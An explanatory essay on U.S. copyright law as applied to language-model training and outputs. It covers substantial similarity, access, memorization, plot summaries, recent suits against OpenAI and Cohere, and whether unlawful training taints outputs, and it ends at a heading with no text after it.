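# Copyright risk from language-model outputs: tainted training, clean-room rewriting and liability

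## What must a copyright owner prove?

A language model is a computer program that generates text or code piece by piece, using statistical patterns that its developer extracted from a very large body of existing writing, much of it under copyright. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), staff of the California Legislature counted more than 50 lawsuits in which authors, artists and publishers were challenging how developers train such systems. A novelist or programmer who only uses a finished model may never have seen the works in the training data, but the owner of one of those works might still sue over the generated text, or over a book or product built from it. In the United States, whether such a suit could succeed depends first on ordinary infringement law, which judges developed in cases about songs, plays, films and novels.

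### Rights in expression, not in ideas

*17 U.S.C. §106* lists the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include distribution and public performance. The two that matter most here are the right to reproduce the work in copies and the right to prepare derivative works "based upon" it. A derivative work recasts or adapts an earlier one, as a translation or a film version does. According to the legislative notes printed with the section in the *2010 US Code* (2010), a new work must incorporate some portion of the earlier one to infringe the derivative-work right. A detailed commentary on a novel or a piece of music inspired by the novel would not normally do so.

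Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas or facts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes model jury instructions. Its *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of facts that nobody can own. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, which is important for software. Judges also refuse protection where an idea can be expressed in only one way (the merger doctrine). They protect stock treatments of a subject, known as *scènes à faire*, only against virtually identical copying, according to the commentary on the Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test*.

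In a novel, the premise is an idea and the sentences are expression. Characters and the order of events fall somewhere in between, and how far copyright protects them depends largely on how detailed they are.

### Copying in fact and substantial similarity

The owner must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work, according to the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying*. They must show that each is more likely than not.

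To prove "copying", a copyright owner must show two separate things, which are often confused. *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a Ninth Circuit case, explains the difference clearly. In that case, the estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" came from Wolfe's song "Taurus". The owner must show copying in fact, meaning that the defendant's work came from the owner's and was not created independently. The owner must also show unlawful appropriation, which requires the works to share enough protected expression to be substantially similar. Shared ideas or facts don't count.

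Similarity therefore does two jobs. As evidence of copying in fact, any telling resemblance will do, including a resemblance in material that nobody owns. For unlawful appropriation, only protected expression counts. Ninth Circuit courts test for it in two steps. In the extrinsic test they compare specific expressive elements objectively, often with expert help, after setting aside the unprotected ones. In the intrinsic test the jury decides, without experts, whether an ordinary reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in overall concept and feel. (For computer programs many courts use a more elaborate filter, abstraction-filtration-comparison.)

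A defendant can lose on copying in fact and still win the case. The tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg admitted basing a tattoo of Miles Davis on a photograph by Jeffrey Sedlik. The jury found no infringement, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in January 2026, as the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman reports in *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*. Two concurring opinions cast doubt on the extrinsic and intrinsic tests, so courts may change how they compare works. The requirement that protected expression be similar is much older than these tests and does not depend on them.

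### Access and independent creation

Few defendants admit to copying, but the owner can prove it circumstantially by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities point to copying. Access means a reasonable opportunity, rather than a bare possibility, to see or hear the original before making the later work. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, an owner can show a chain of events linking the work to the defendant, such as both having dealt with the same publisher, or show that the work circulated widely. Posting a work on a website does not count as wide circulation. In *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a photographer who had posted pictures on Instagram failed to show access because the theory that the defendant had come across them was speculation.

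Training data can make access easier to prove. A developer that downloads a bulk archive of the web has copied everything in it, including pages no person has looked at. Common Crawl, one archive that developers use, holds more than 300 billion pages. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, as suggesting that evidence of training on a work might show access to it. The paper also notes that such evidence is hard to get, because developers seldom publish their full training data, and a defendant can call any overlap a coincidence and demand proof that the work was in the data.

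A copyright owner usually proves copying by showing access and substantial similarity, which together raise a presumption of copying. The defendant can rebut it with evidence of independent creation, meaning that they made a similar work without copying. When two works are so alike that copying is the only sensible explanation, courts call this striking similarity, and it can stand in for missing evidence of access.

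Independent creation is a complete defence, however close the resemblance. The commentary on the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* cites a 1971 dispute between jewellers over a pin. The defendants had access to the plaintiff's pin and theirs was obviously similar, but the trial court found that they had designed it independently, and the appeals court let that finding stand. A model's developer will find this defence harder to use if the original was in the training data. The developer would need another explanation for the overlap, such as a common source or a standard way of writing the same thing.

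For decades the Ninth Circuit also had an "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity the owner had to show. The court abolished the rule in *Skidmore*. The jury there had found that Led Zeppelin's members had access to "Taurus" (Jimmy Page owned a copy of the album) but that the songs were not substantially similar, and the estate argued that the trial judge should have told the jury about the rule. The court reasoned that the rule fails at the extreme, because complete access with no similarity cannot be infringement, and that nobody had explained how the sliding scale should work in between. It also thought access had become too easy to prove, now that so much is available on demand, to reduce the similarity required. Access can still help to prove copying in fact, but it "in no way can prove substantial similarity".

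The change matters more for language models than for rock bands, because a developer that trains on a large share of the public web has access, in the legal sense, to an enormous number of works. Under the old rule, the owner of each one could have argued for a lower standard of proof.

### Forgetting the source is no defence

George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" is an example of a defendant copying without knowing it. The Chiffons' 1962 recording of "He's So Fine" spent five weeks at number one in the United States and reached the English charts while Harrison was in the Beatles. The song consists mainly of one short phrase sung four times, then another sung four times. Harrison's song used the first phrase four times and the second three times, over identical harmonies. Both songs also had the same grace note, a brief ornamental note, in the second repetition of the second phrase. Neither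 phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert witness had never come across the two in that sequence. In a commentary on the case, Charles Cronin compares the shared grace note to a copied mistake because it is hard to explain except by copying.

After questioning Harrison at length about how the song was composed, the trial judge in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (Owen, 1976) concluded that neither Harrison nor Billy Preston, who first recorded it, realised they were using the earlier tune. Owen thought Harrison's subconscious had supplied a combination that "already had worked" in a song Harrison no longer remembered. He held that this was still infringement, and "no less so even though subconsciously accomplished". He also thought it made no difference that Preston may have come up with some of the notes himself.

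Liability for copyright infringement does not depend on intent, though intent can affect damages. The appeals court confirmed in *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the dispute over the song "Blurred Lines", that infringement does not require guilty knowledge, according to the court's summary reproduced by Docket Alarm.

The comparison with a model that reproduces a passage from its training data holds up to a point, because not recognising the passage is no defence for someone who publishes it. But Harrison had heard the song, whereas a model's user may have encountered the original only through the model, and *Bright Tunes* does not settle whose access counts in that case. Owen also found the two songs virtually identical apart from one phrase, and an owner who relies on subconscious copying must still prove substantial similarity.

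### Where a claim can attach

A rough account of how a model works helps show what an owner might sue over. The developer converts text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, start out random. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts them slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), training on a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" makes "people" a more likely continuation of "There are few". To generate text, the system computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats.

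A language model's output is usually new text. But sometimes the most likely continuation is a passage from its training data, and the model reproduces it exactly or almost exactly. Researchers call this memorization.

An owner can object to the copying done for training, to the model itself, or to a particular output. These are separate claims, often against different defendants.

**Acquisition and training.** Developers download works, convert and filter them, and copy them again onto the training machines. Most commenters to the Copyright Office accepted, or did not dispute, that collecting and preparing the data involves reproduction in the legal sense. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo that reproduction. The developer is the natural defendant, and the claim does not depend on what the model later generates.

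Whether a model's weights are themselves a copy is more contentious. If a model can produce a near-exact copy of a work when nothing in the prompt supplies it, the expression must be in the weights in some form, much as a JPEG file stores a picture as numerical coefficients. On the other side, the advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set contains around 80,000 gigabytes of images. No compression could fit all of those images into the model, but it may still contain some of them.

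The Copyright Office concluded that copying a model's weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. The Office does not decide cases, but two early rulings fit its view. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta's Llama models could output copies of their books, and the judge called it "nonsensical" to treat the models as infringing derivative works. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that protected elements of their art remained inside the model, and the judge let the claim proceed even against a company that had only downloaded and used the model.

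To decide whether an output infringes, the court compares a particular piece of generated text with a particular original, using the tests above. A near-exact replica of a news story probably infringes, but a text that shares no protected expression with the original does not, whatever happened during training.

A defendant can plead fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, against any of these claims. Courts weigh four statutory factors together: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the defendant took; and the effect on the original's market or value. They judge each use separately, so training a model on a book might be fair even if reproducing a page of the book in the model's output is not.

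In December 2025 the California Legislature's staff still regarded the lawfulness of training as one of the most significant unresolved issues in intellectual property. Two rulings that year had reached different results. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* the court rejected fair use for a legal research tool trained with Westlaw's case summaries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as Mukherjee and Chang describe it, the court accepted training on lawfully obtained books but did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated ones. Output that contains no protected expression does not infringe, so it needs no fair use defense.

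### Three senses of taint

People often describe a model's output as "tainted" by copyrighted training data. The word can mean at least three things:

- Factual taint is a plain matter of history: the work was in the training data.
- Evidential taint means that this history helps an owner prove copying in fact.
- Legal taint means that the link to the copied material creates liability.

Suppose a novelist publishes a book about a village pharmacist who starts receiving prescriptions dated a week in the future. A developer trains a model on it. A user then asks the model for a short story and gets one about a pharmacist in a large city who receives prescriptions from the future. The characters, events, setting and wording are different.

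The story has factual taint because the novel was in the training data. It also has some evidential taint, because training on the novel is evidence of access and the odd shared premise might persuade a jury that the story came from the book. A sceptical jury might instead attribute the premise to coincidence, or to the many other stories about messages from the future. Which view prevails hardly matters to the claim against this story. Even if the user conceded copying in fact, as Von Drachenberg in effect did with the photograph, the novelist would still have to show similarity in protected expression, and the two works share only an idea. The story is not a derivative work either, because it incorporates none of the novel's expression, so on these facts it has no legal taint.

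The novelist may still have a claim against the developer for copying the book, particularly if the copy was pirated, and perhaps another over the weights if the model has memorized long passages. Neither claim makes the pharmacist story infringing. For that, a court would have to hold that unlawful copying at an early stage makes later work infringing even when it contains none of the original. Lawyers call a related problem intermediate copying, where someone copies a work while developing a product that does not contain the work's expression. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to presume taint in some models that developers build from the outputs of an infringing one, but they propose this as a reform and do not claim it is current law.

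The result could change if the model's story also included the pharmacist's dead brother and his quarrel with the village doctor, and used the same forged prescription to bring the two together in the last chapter. The novelist could then argue that the story took the book's particular plot and characters as well as its premise.

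## When does generated prose infringe?

The broadest claim about generated text is that all of it infringes, because every output of a language model is a derivative work of everything in the training data. Copyright owners would then have to show only that the developer copied their work. Authors and artists made versions of this claim in the first wave of lawsuits. It would have spared them the hardest part of a copyright case, which is comparing the output with the original work.

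### Is every output a derivative work?

The theory that a model's output is a derivative work of its training data is stronger than its record in court suggests. The statute gives an owner control over works "based upon" the original, and a model's output derives from its training data in a fairly literal sense. Everything the model can do, down to placing a comma, comes from training on other people's writing, and removing the books from that training makes the output worse.

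The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, who sued over the image model Stable Diffusion, argued that plaintiffs with direct proof of copying should not also have to show substantial similarity, since courts look for resemblance partly because defendants deny copying. The judge was sceptical, as Philipp recounts in *Judge Throws Out Most of Artists' AI Copyright Infringement Claims*. Output images would have to be substantially similar to the protected works to be infringing derivatives, and no image generated from a text prompt was likely to closely match any specific picture in the training data. The 2024 ruling that let the artists proceed concerned what remained inside the model, not the images it produced.

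Writers did no better. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023) dismissed the authors' derivative-work theory. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a judge rejected most of the claims that Sarah Silverman, Michael Chabon and other authors brought over ChatGPT (Holloway, *The Latest Legal Developments in Artists vs. AI*).

In their argument about proof, the artists confuse two uses of similarity, as evidence that the defendant copied and as the test of whether the copying infringes. Direct proof of copying establishes only that the defendant copied, which is why the tattoo artist could admit using the photograph of Miles Davis and still win.

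The argument from "based upon" would make too much writing infringing. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million novels and a user asks it for a thank-you note to a plumber. Each novelist would have a claim to the note, even though none of them could point to a line of theirs in it. Much the same would be true of a note written by a person who learned English from library books. Unlike that person, the developer makes a digital copy of each book. The copyright owner can sue over those copies, but they don't give the owner a claim to the thank-you note.

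Later plaintiffs have instead filed many pages of outputs. A group of publishers suing the Canadian AI company Cohere submitted 75 examples that ran to 125 pages, according to Judge McMahon's (2025) *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. The New York Times and other newspapers had already submitted more than 100 pages to another judge.

### The ordinary observer and the more discerning one

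The suits against Cohere and OpenAI are in federal court in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. Judges there use the ordinary-observer test instead of the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic and intrinsic tests. They normally ask whether an average lay observer would overlook the differences between two works and conclude that one came from the other.

The ordinary observer test suits works that are creative throughout, but it works poorly for news. A lay reader of two articles about the same storm will notice the same town, wind speed and death toll in both, and may suspect copying for that reason alone. So when a work mixes protected and unprotected material, courts apply a "more discerning" version of the test and ask whether the two works are substantially similar in their protected elements only.

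In practice, the judge sets aside the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect and looks at what remains. In a news article, that is mostly the wording and any original selection and arrangement of the facts. Much more remains in a novel, because the author invented the events as well as the wording.

No fixed amount of copying marks the line for infringement. In McMahon's account, the copying must be sufficient in both quantity and quality. Cohere argued that *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, a 1999 Second Circuit decision on news reports, supports a rule of thumb that taking about a fifth of an article is generally safe and taking well over half usually isn't. McMahon replied that the *Nihon* court had expressly declined to set any such threshold, writing that "It is not possible to determine infringement through a simple word count." The same court did say that writers are fairly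 safe if they report the facts in a different arrangement, with different sentence structure and phrasing.

### Summaries of novels

The ruling that has alarmed people most concerns plot summaries. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, oversees consolidated suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The authors objected, among other things, that ChatGPT could accurately summarize their books and outline possible sequels. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss that part of the case, and on 27 October 2025 he refused.

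OpenAI argued that the judge had nothing to compare because the authors had attached no outputs to their complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein considered the outputs the authors had submitted while opposing the motion. He readily found that they had adequately alleged actual copying, because they had alleged that OpenAI had access to their books and that the outputs came from those books, and a judge assumes such allegations are true at this stage.

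He then discussed two outputs in detail: a long summary of George R.R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He wrote that a more discerning observer could "easily conclude" that the summary was substantially similar to the novel, in part because it conveyed the book's tone and feel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". A reasonable jury could find the same of the sequel outline, which used Martin's setting, plot and characters.

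Whether a summary of a novel infringes depends very little on shared wording. Figures in the motion that OpenAI (2026) filed in the book cases imply that *A Game of Thrones* is about 300,000 words long. A 600-word summary would be 0.2% of that length and might not repeat a single sentence. If such a summary infringes, it does so because the events and characters Martin invented are themselves his expression.

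Stein relied on the precedents of *Twin Peaks*, a dispute over a book that retold the television series, and *Penguin Random House v. Colting*, as Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* explains. Both cases involved works that summarised plots in detail. He called ChatGPT's versions attempts at "abridgment or condensation", but admitted they were less detailed than the summaries in those cases.

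OpenAI's best counterexample was *The Door*, a mystery by Mary Roberts Rinehart. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI must face copyright infringement* (2025) reproduces the passage in which the company argued that a person who sums up the book's last chapter as "the butler did it" surely infringes nothing. OpenAI is right that some summaries are too thin to infringe, but Stein's ruling didn't require all of them to infringe. He declined to rule on most of the outputs before him, which were "significantly less detailed" than the two he discussed, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright suits. Nobody yet knows where the line for infringement falls between the butler summary and the *Game of Thrones* summary.

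Critics of the ruling worry about its effect on everyone else who summarises books. Techdirt was surprised by how easily the judge had reached his view, and the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) titled his post on the ruling "Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)". Encyclopedias, reviewers and students all retell plots, sometimes at length, and the similarity test is the same whether a person or a model wrote the retelling.

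Stein expressed no view on fair use, which partly answers the critics. A reviewer who retells half a plot in order to criticise it has a defence that a seller of condensed novels probably lacks. The critics still have a point, because a defendant who pleads fair use has to prove it. If detailed summaries are infringing on their face, every summariser who is sued starts with that burden. The ruling was also only a refusal to dismiss, which means a jury could find similarity, and no jury has yet done so.

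### Summaries of news

Six months earlier, in April 2025, Stein had rejected a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of news articles in *New York Times v. Microsoft*. Those summaries restated material that nobody owns, and they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. OpenAI cited this ruling to defend the summaries of novels, but Stein distinguished the two kinds of summary, as Loeb & Loeb explain. Martin invented plot events such as a dragon hatching, whereas a news report describes real events such as a judge's appointment.

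On 13 November 2025, in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, McMahon let a claim over news summaries go ahead, in apparent disagreement with Stein. The publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and the *Guardian*, had sued over Cohere's Command models. Much of their case concerned retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches web pages in response to a user's question and the model uses them to write its answer. They alleged that Command delivered full copies of their articles, long excerpts and what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere moved to dismiss the direct infringement claim only as far as it rested on the summaries, arguing that Command had put the facts into new sentences.

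The publishers said that 50 of the 75 examples in their exhibits included verbatim copying and that the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. When their investigators typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. McMahon compared outputs like this with the articles and concluded that the publishers had alleged enough copying, in quantity and quality, for a jury to consider.

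So she had little occasion to decide whether a chatbot infringes when it really does restate a news story in its own words. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) calls Cohere's argument "almost frivolous" in light of the exhibits, and suggests that the company might have meant only the summaries that didn't reproduce text. McMahon did not read the motion that way. She agreed with Stein that anyone may republish the facts, and the two rulings are easy to reconcile given what the outputs contained.

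Retrieval also makes this case a poor guide to training, because a model can repeat an article without having memorized it if the system has just supplied the text. The publishers also alleged that, with retrieval switched off, Command often made up the text of an article a user asked for and presented it under the publisher's name. They brought that claim under trademark law, since a fabricated article contains none of the real one's sentences.

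Cohere objected that the examples came from the publishers' own investigators and that no genuine user would behave that way. McMahon thought this no reason to dismiss, because chatbot infringement usually happens where the copyright owner can't see it. In December 2025 Stein took a similar view of a suit by Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable. He reasoned that if ChatGPT had given Ziff Davis copies of its own articles, it had plausibly given them to others (Stein, *Opinion & Order*, 2025). Such evidence may count for less later, when a judge asks how often ordinary use produces a copy. The Cohere case had not reached that stage by June 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI (Weld, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, 2026).

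News publishers without exhibits like those in the Cohere case have a harder task. They must show either that chatbots use their prose as well as their facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism, according to experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*. Much of OpenAI's defence relies on the difficulty of showing that chatbots use more than facts. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its lawyers say that no newspaper can stop ChatGPT from telling people who the New York Philharmonic's new music director is, or how long an iPhone battery lasts. They also point out that the works in the suit include sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snowfall totals, which have little or no expression to protect. OpenAI's expert found only 24 verbatim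 reproductions of the publishers' works in a sample of 20 million conversations.

The second route, market dilution, does not depend on similarity between generated and human work. The argument, which falls under the fourth fair-use factor, is that a flood of generated articles or novels may depress demand for human ones even if no generated work copies any of them. A court that accepted this argument might hold the training unlawful, but it would not follow that any particular generated article infringed.

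### Borrowing from a genre

Artists and novelists often sue over similarities that turn out to be common to a whole genre. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, designed covers for Sandra Brown's thrillers and romances. He alleged that her publisher, Hachette, used AI to create newer covers that closely mimicked his. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed his claims because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

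The dispute was about pictures, but the same reasoning applies to prose. Although Santora said that AI had made the covers, he still had to show that they copied his expression. That is difficult with romance covers, which, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* points out, tend to share dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold typography. He may get another chance, as the "for now" in the headline suggests.

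A lawsuit that didn't involve AI better shows how the same problem plays out in fiction. Lynne Freeman, who had written six drafts and nine sets of notes for a young adult paranormal romance, sued Tracy Deebs-Elkenaney, who writes as Tracy Wolff, over the four-book *Crave* series. In March 2026 the judge compared the works and granted the defendants summary judgment. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), the works shared the stock material of young adult "romantasy", a blend of romance and fantasy. Many readers would probably have noticed the resemblance, but once the judge set aside what every book of the type contains, too little similarity remained to support Freeman's claim.

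Someone who asks a model for a romantasy novel and gets the usual brooding stranger and hidden powers is in a similar position. The model's tendency to produce typical material may even lower the risk. The risk rises when the text includes an odd, specific detail that appears in only one earlier book.

### Four outputs from one novel

The imaginary novel about the village pharmacist can serve again. Suppose its third chapter opens like this:

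> The prescription was for Mrs Hale's heart, and it was dated next Thursday. Orrin read it twice, then held it up to the window, as if daylight might correct the doctor's handwriting. On Thursday the church bell rang at noon, and he knew before he counted who it was for.

**A verbatim passage.** If a user asks for the chapter and the model reproduces it word for word, both tests are easy to apply, because the whole chapter is the novelist's expression and the output contains all of it. A claim over only three sentences would be weaker, because they are a tiny part of a long book. A user who quotes them in an essay on the author's style also has a good fair-use argument. But no word count makes copying safe, and a court would also consider how important the sentences are to the book.

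**A close paraphrase.** Now suppose the model writes this:

> The slip was for Mrs Hale's heart medicine and was dated the following Thursday. Orrin read it again and held it up to the window, as though sunlight could mend the doctor's scrawl. On Thursday the church bell rang at noon, and he knew whose it was without counting.

A reader would immediately recognize the source of this paraphrase, even though a program that searches for long matching strings would find few matches. The paraphrase keeps the names, the order of events, the joke about the handwriting and the unfinished count of the bell, all of which the novelist made up. A whole chapter paraphrased this way would very likely infringe.

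The answer changes if the original is a newspaper report of a real death. The prescription, its date, Mrs Hale and the bell at noon are then facts, and a rival reporter may use them all. The joke about daylight would still belong to the first reporter, as perhaps would an unusual arrangement of the facts. *Nihon* would permit a paraphrase that dropped the joke and reordered the rest.

**A detailed plot summary** might take 600 words to go through the novel in order: Orrin's dead brother, the quarrel with the doctor, each prescription and its result, and the forgery that brings the two men together in the last chapter. Anyone may repeat the book's premise, but on Stein's reasoning a jury could find a summary this detailed substantially similar to the novel, even if it used none of the novelist's sentences. The case would then probably depend on fair use, and it would matter a good deal whether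 the summary introduced a critical essay or gave readers a way to skip the book.

**A pastiche.** Asked for something in the novelist's style, the model might write:

> The lamp was for ships, and no ship had passed since March. Edda lit it anyway, then sat down facing the wall, as if the sea might prefer not to have an audience.

The rhythm and the trick of ending on a small absurd "as if" are the same, and an admirer of the novel might well guess whose work the model was imitating. But an author can't own a style, and the lighthouse keeper, her lamp and the empty sea are new. Stein's mention of "tone and feel" in the *Game of Thrones* ruling doesn't change this, because he was describing a summary that conveyed them through Martin's own plot and characters.

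Keeping the characters is riskier than keeping the style. If the user asks for a sequel in which Orrin finds a prescription in his own name, the output will be closer to infringement than the lighthouse example, even if the model writes it in flat prose that sounds nothing like the novelist. The sequel considered by Stein had this problem even though it was only an outline.

### Where the OpenAI cases stand

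Stein may soon say more, because on 4 September 2026 both sides in the OpenAI litigation asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where no material fact is in genuine dispute. According to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, the authors want him to hold that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating their books, copying them for training and trading them with each other, and to reject the fair-use defence. OpenAI wants him to hold that training was fair use, and in the news cases it asks for the same ruling on ChatGPT's web-browsing feature.

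PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers filed a 76-page opposition on 23 October. Among outside parties, the United States (2026) supported fair use, warning that misreading the doctrine would hold back creative and scientific progress. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, replied that training has no transformative purpose and that a market for licensing training data already exists.

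Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that a court should judge the use of books in training by what the model outputs under realistic conditions. Some opponents of fair use still make a version of the every-output theory, saying that a model "absorbs" the expressive value of the books it trains on. Sag calls such assertions vague.

Stein agreed to a later deadline, which made the last summary-judgment replies due on 6 November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that publishers with claims to 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision on 2 November. By late November, OpenAI's list of filings in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* showed no summary-judgment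 ruling.

Stein's decision will cover older models. The book cases concern GPT-3 through GPT-4o mini, and in December 2025 he put claims over GPT-5 and several other newer models on hold.

It may also leave the summaries unresolved. After the October 2025 ruling, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* counted three separate claims by the authors, over pirated downloads, training and outputs, and expected OpenAI to attack the outputs claim again at summary judgment. But OpenAI's motion in the book cases argues fair use throughout. On market harm, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online and have cost the authors no sales. The authors' motion, as the Guild describes it, doesn't ask for a ruling on the summaries either. In the news cases, OpenAI says in a footnote that any claim about a particular output "would require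 a separate analysis of copyright infringement".

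## Does unlawful copying taint a product that copies nothing?

Suppose a court decides that a developer had no right to copy the books it used for training. The developer will be liable to the authors for those copies. It is harder to see why anyone would be liable to them for a short story the model generates a year later, if the story shares no protected expression with any of the books. People who think the unlawful copying should taint the story often call the story "the fruit of the poisonous tree", a phrase from American criminal procedure.

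### The rule in criminal cases

In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal agents arrested two of a lumber company's owners and, while holding them, cleared its office of papers without legal authority. A judge ordered the government to return the papers, but prosecutors had already studied and copied them, and they used what they had learned to subpoena the originals. The Supreme Court did not allow this. A ban on illegal searches would mean little if the government could return what it took and still use what it had learned from it.

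The phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" dates from *Nardone v. United States* (1939), in which agents had tapped telephones illegally. The Supreme Court had already ruled out the conversations as evidence, and it now let the defendants challenge other evidence that the taps had led to.

*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) shows the limits of the exclusionary rule. Narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's laundry and arrested him unlawfully. Toy told them about Johnny Yee, who surrendered some heroin and named Toy and Wong Sun as his suppliers. The Court excluded Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against him. The agents had also arrested Wong Sun unlawfully, but they released him, and he returned voluntarily several days later and confessed. The Court let prosecutors use his confession because so little connected it with the arrest. They could also use the heroin against Wong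 Sun because taking it from Yee had not violated Wong Sun's rights.

Courts ask whether the police got the evidence by exploiting their illegal act, not just whether they would have found it without that act. Under the attenuation doctrine, prosecutors can use evidence if a long enough chain of events separates it from the illegal act. They can also use evidence obtained separately by lawful means, under the independent-source exception, which dates from *Silverthorne*. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984) the Court added an exception for inevitable discovery. A detective had improperly got a murder suspect to reveal where he had left the body, but volunteers were already searching nearby and would soon have found it.

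The rule is meant to deter police misconduct by removing the reward for it. It also lets some guilty people go free, and the exceptions limit how often that happens.

### What carries over to a copyright claim

Very little of the rule fits a private copyright suit, because it keeps evidence out of a trial rather than creating liability. A novelist who sues over a generated story wants to show the story to a jury and recover damages for it.

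The justification for the exclusionary rule also fits copyright poorly. The rule restrains the state, and under *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) prosecutors may even use papers that a private thief stole and passed on to them. Copyright law deters private copyists with financial remedies. The owner can recover damages and the infringer's profits, or can often choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and run up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement.

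The exceptions to the exclusionary rule translate better to copyright. Evidence from an independent source roughly corresponds to independent creation. If attenuation counted, one novel among the millions in a training set would have only a faint connection with any particular sentence of the output. And just as Wong Sun could not object to how the agents got Yee's heroin, a novelist whose book the developer bought in a shop could hardly object that the developer had pirated another writer's. A court that adopted the whole doctrine, exceptions included, might therefore excuse most outputs anyway.

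### How far other rights reach

Private law has to decide how far liability for a wrong extends. In *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, Stanford law professor Lemley (2017) imagines a careless driver causing an accident that leaves the victim without a car and too distracted to prepare a good bid for a contract. The victim's employer loses the contract, its share price falls, and a retired shareholder has a heart attack from the worry. Even if somebody could prove every link, the driver would not have to pay for the heart attack. Lemley then compares how different intellectual-property rights treat a non-infringing product whose maker infringed to develop it.

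Trade secret law goes furthest in extending liability to products that copy nothing. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.* (1953), Dravo learned the plaintiff's secrets while negotiating to buy his company, then decided to enter the market on its own. It used his confidential patent applications to change its own product so as not to infringe. The court held that even this use made Dravo liable, because the secrets had given it a commercial advantage. Trade secret law also protects knowledge of what doesn't work, so a rival who steals a laboratory's record of failed experiments and uses it to avoid repeating them has misused a secret, even though the secret appears nowhere in the rival's product.

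Courts can also take away the head start that a thief gained from the theft. In Lemley's example, Anne needs two years to bring a secret product to market, and its release will reveal the secret. Benjamin steals the secret after one year. A court may keep him off the market for a year, even though anyone else could by then use the information freely.

In patent law, liability usually depends on whether the product itself infringes. A company may start from a patented machine and alter it until it no longer infringes, and courts encourage this. But someone who uses a patented microscope without permission to discover a drug may infringe during the research. Some patent owners have asked for royalties based on the value of what such research produced, and Lemley calls the status of these "reach-through" royalties unclear. In *Monsanto v. DuPont*, a jury awarded $1 billion over DuPont's use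 of a patented soybean line in research, before DuPont had brought its own product to market.

According to Lemley, copyright law doesn't allow reach-through remedies. If someone copies a work while making a product that contains none of it, courts will not ban the product or punish its sale. In many circumstances they also excuse the intermediate copying. For example, a mapmaker may use a rival's copyrighted map to check the accuracy of one made independently. The main authorities for excusing intermediate copying are two decisions about video games.

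### Sega's cartridges

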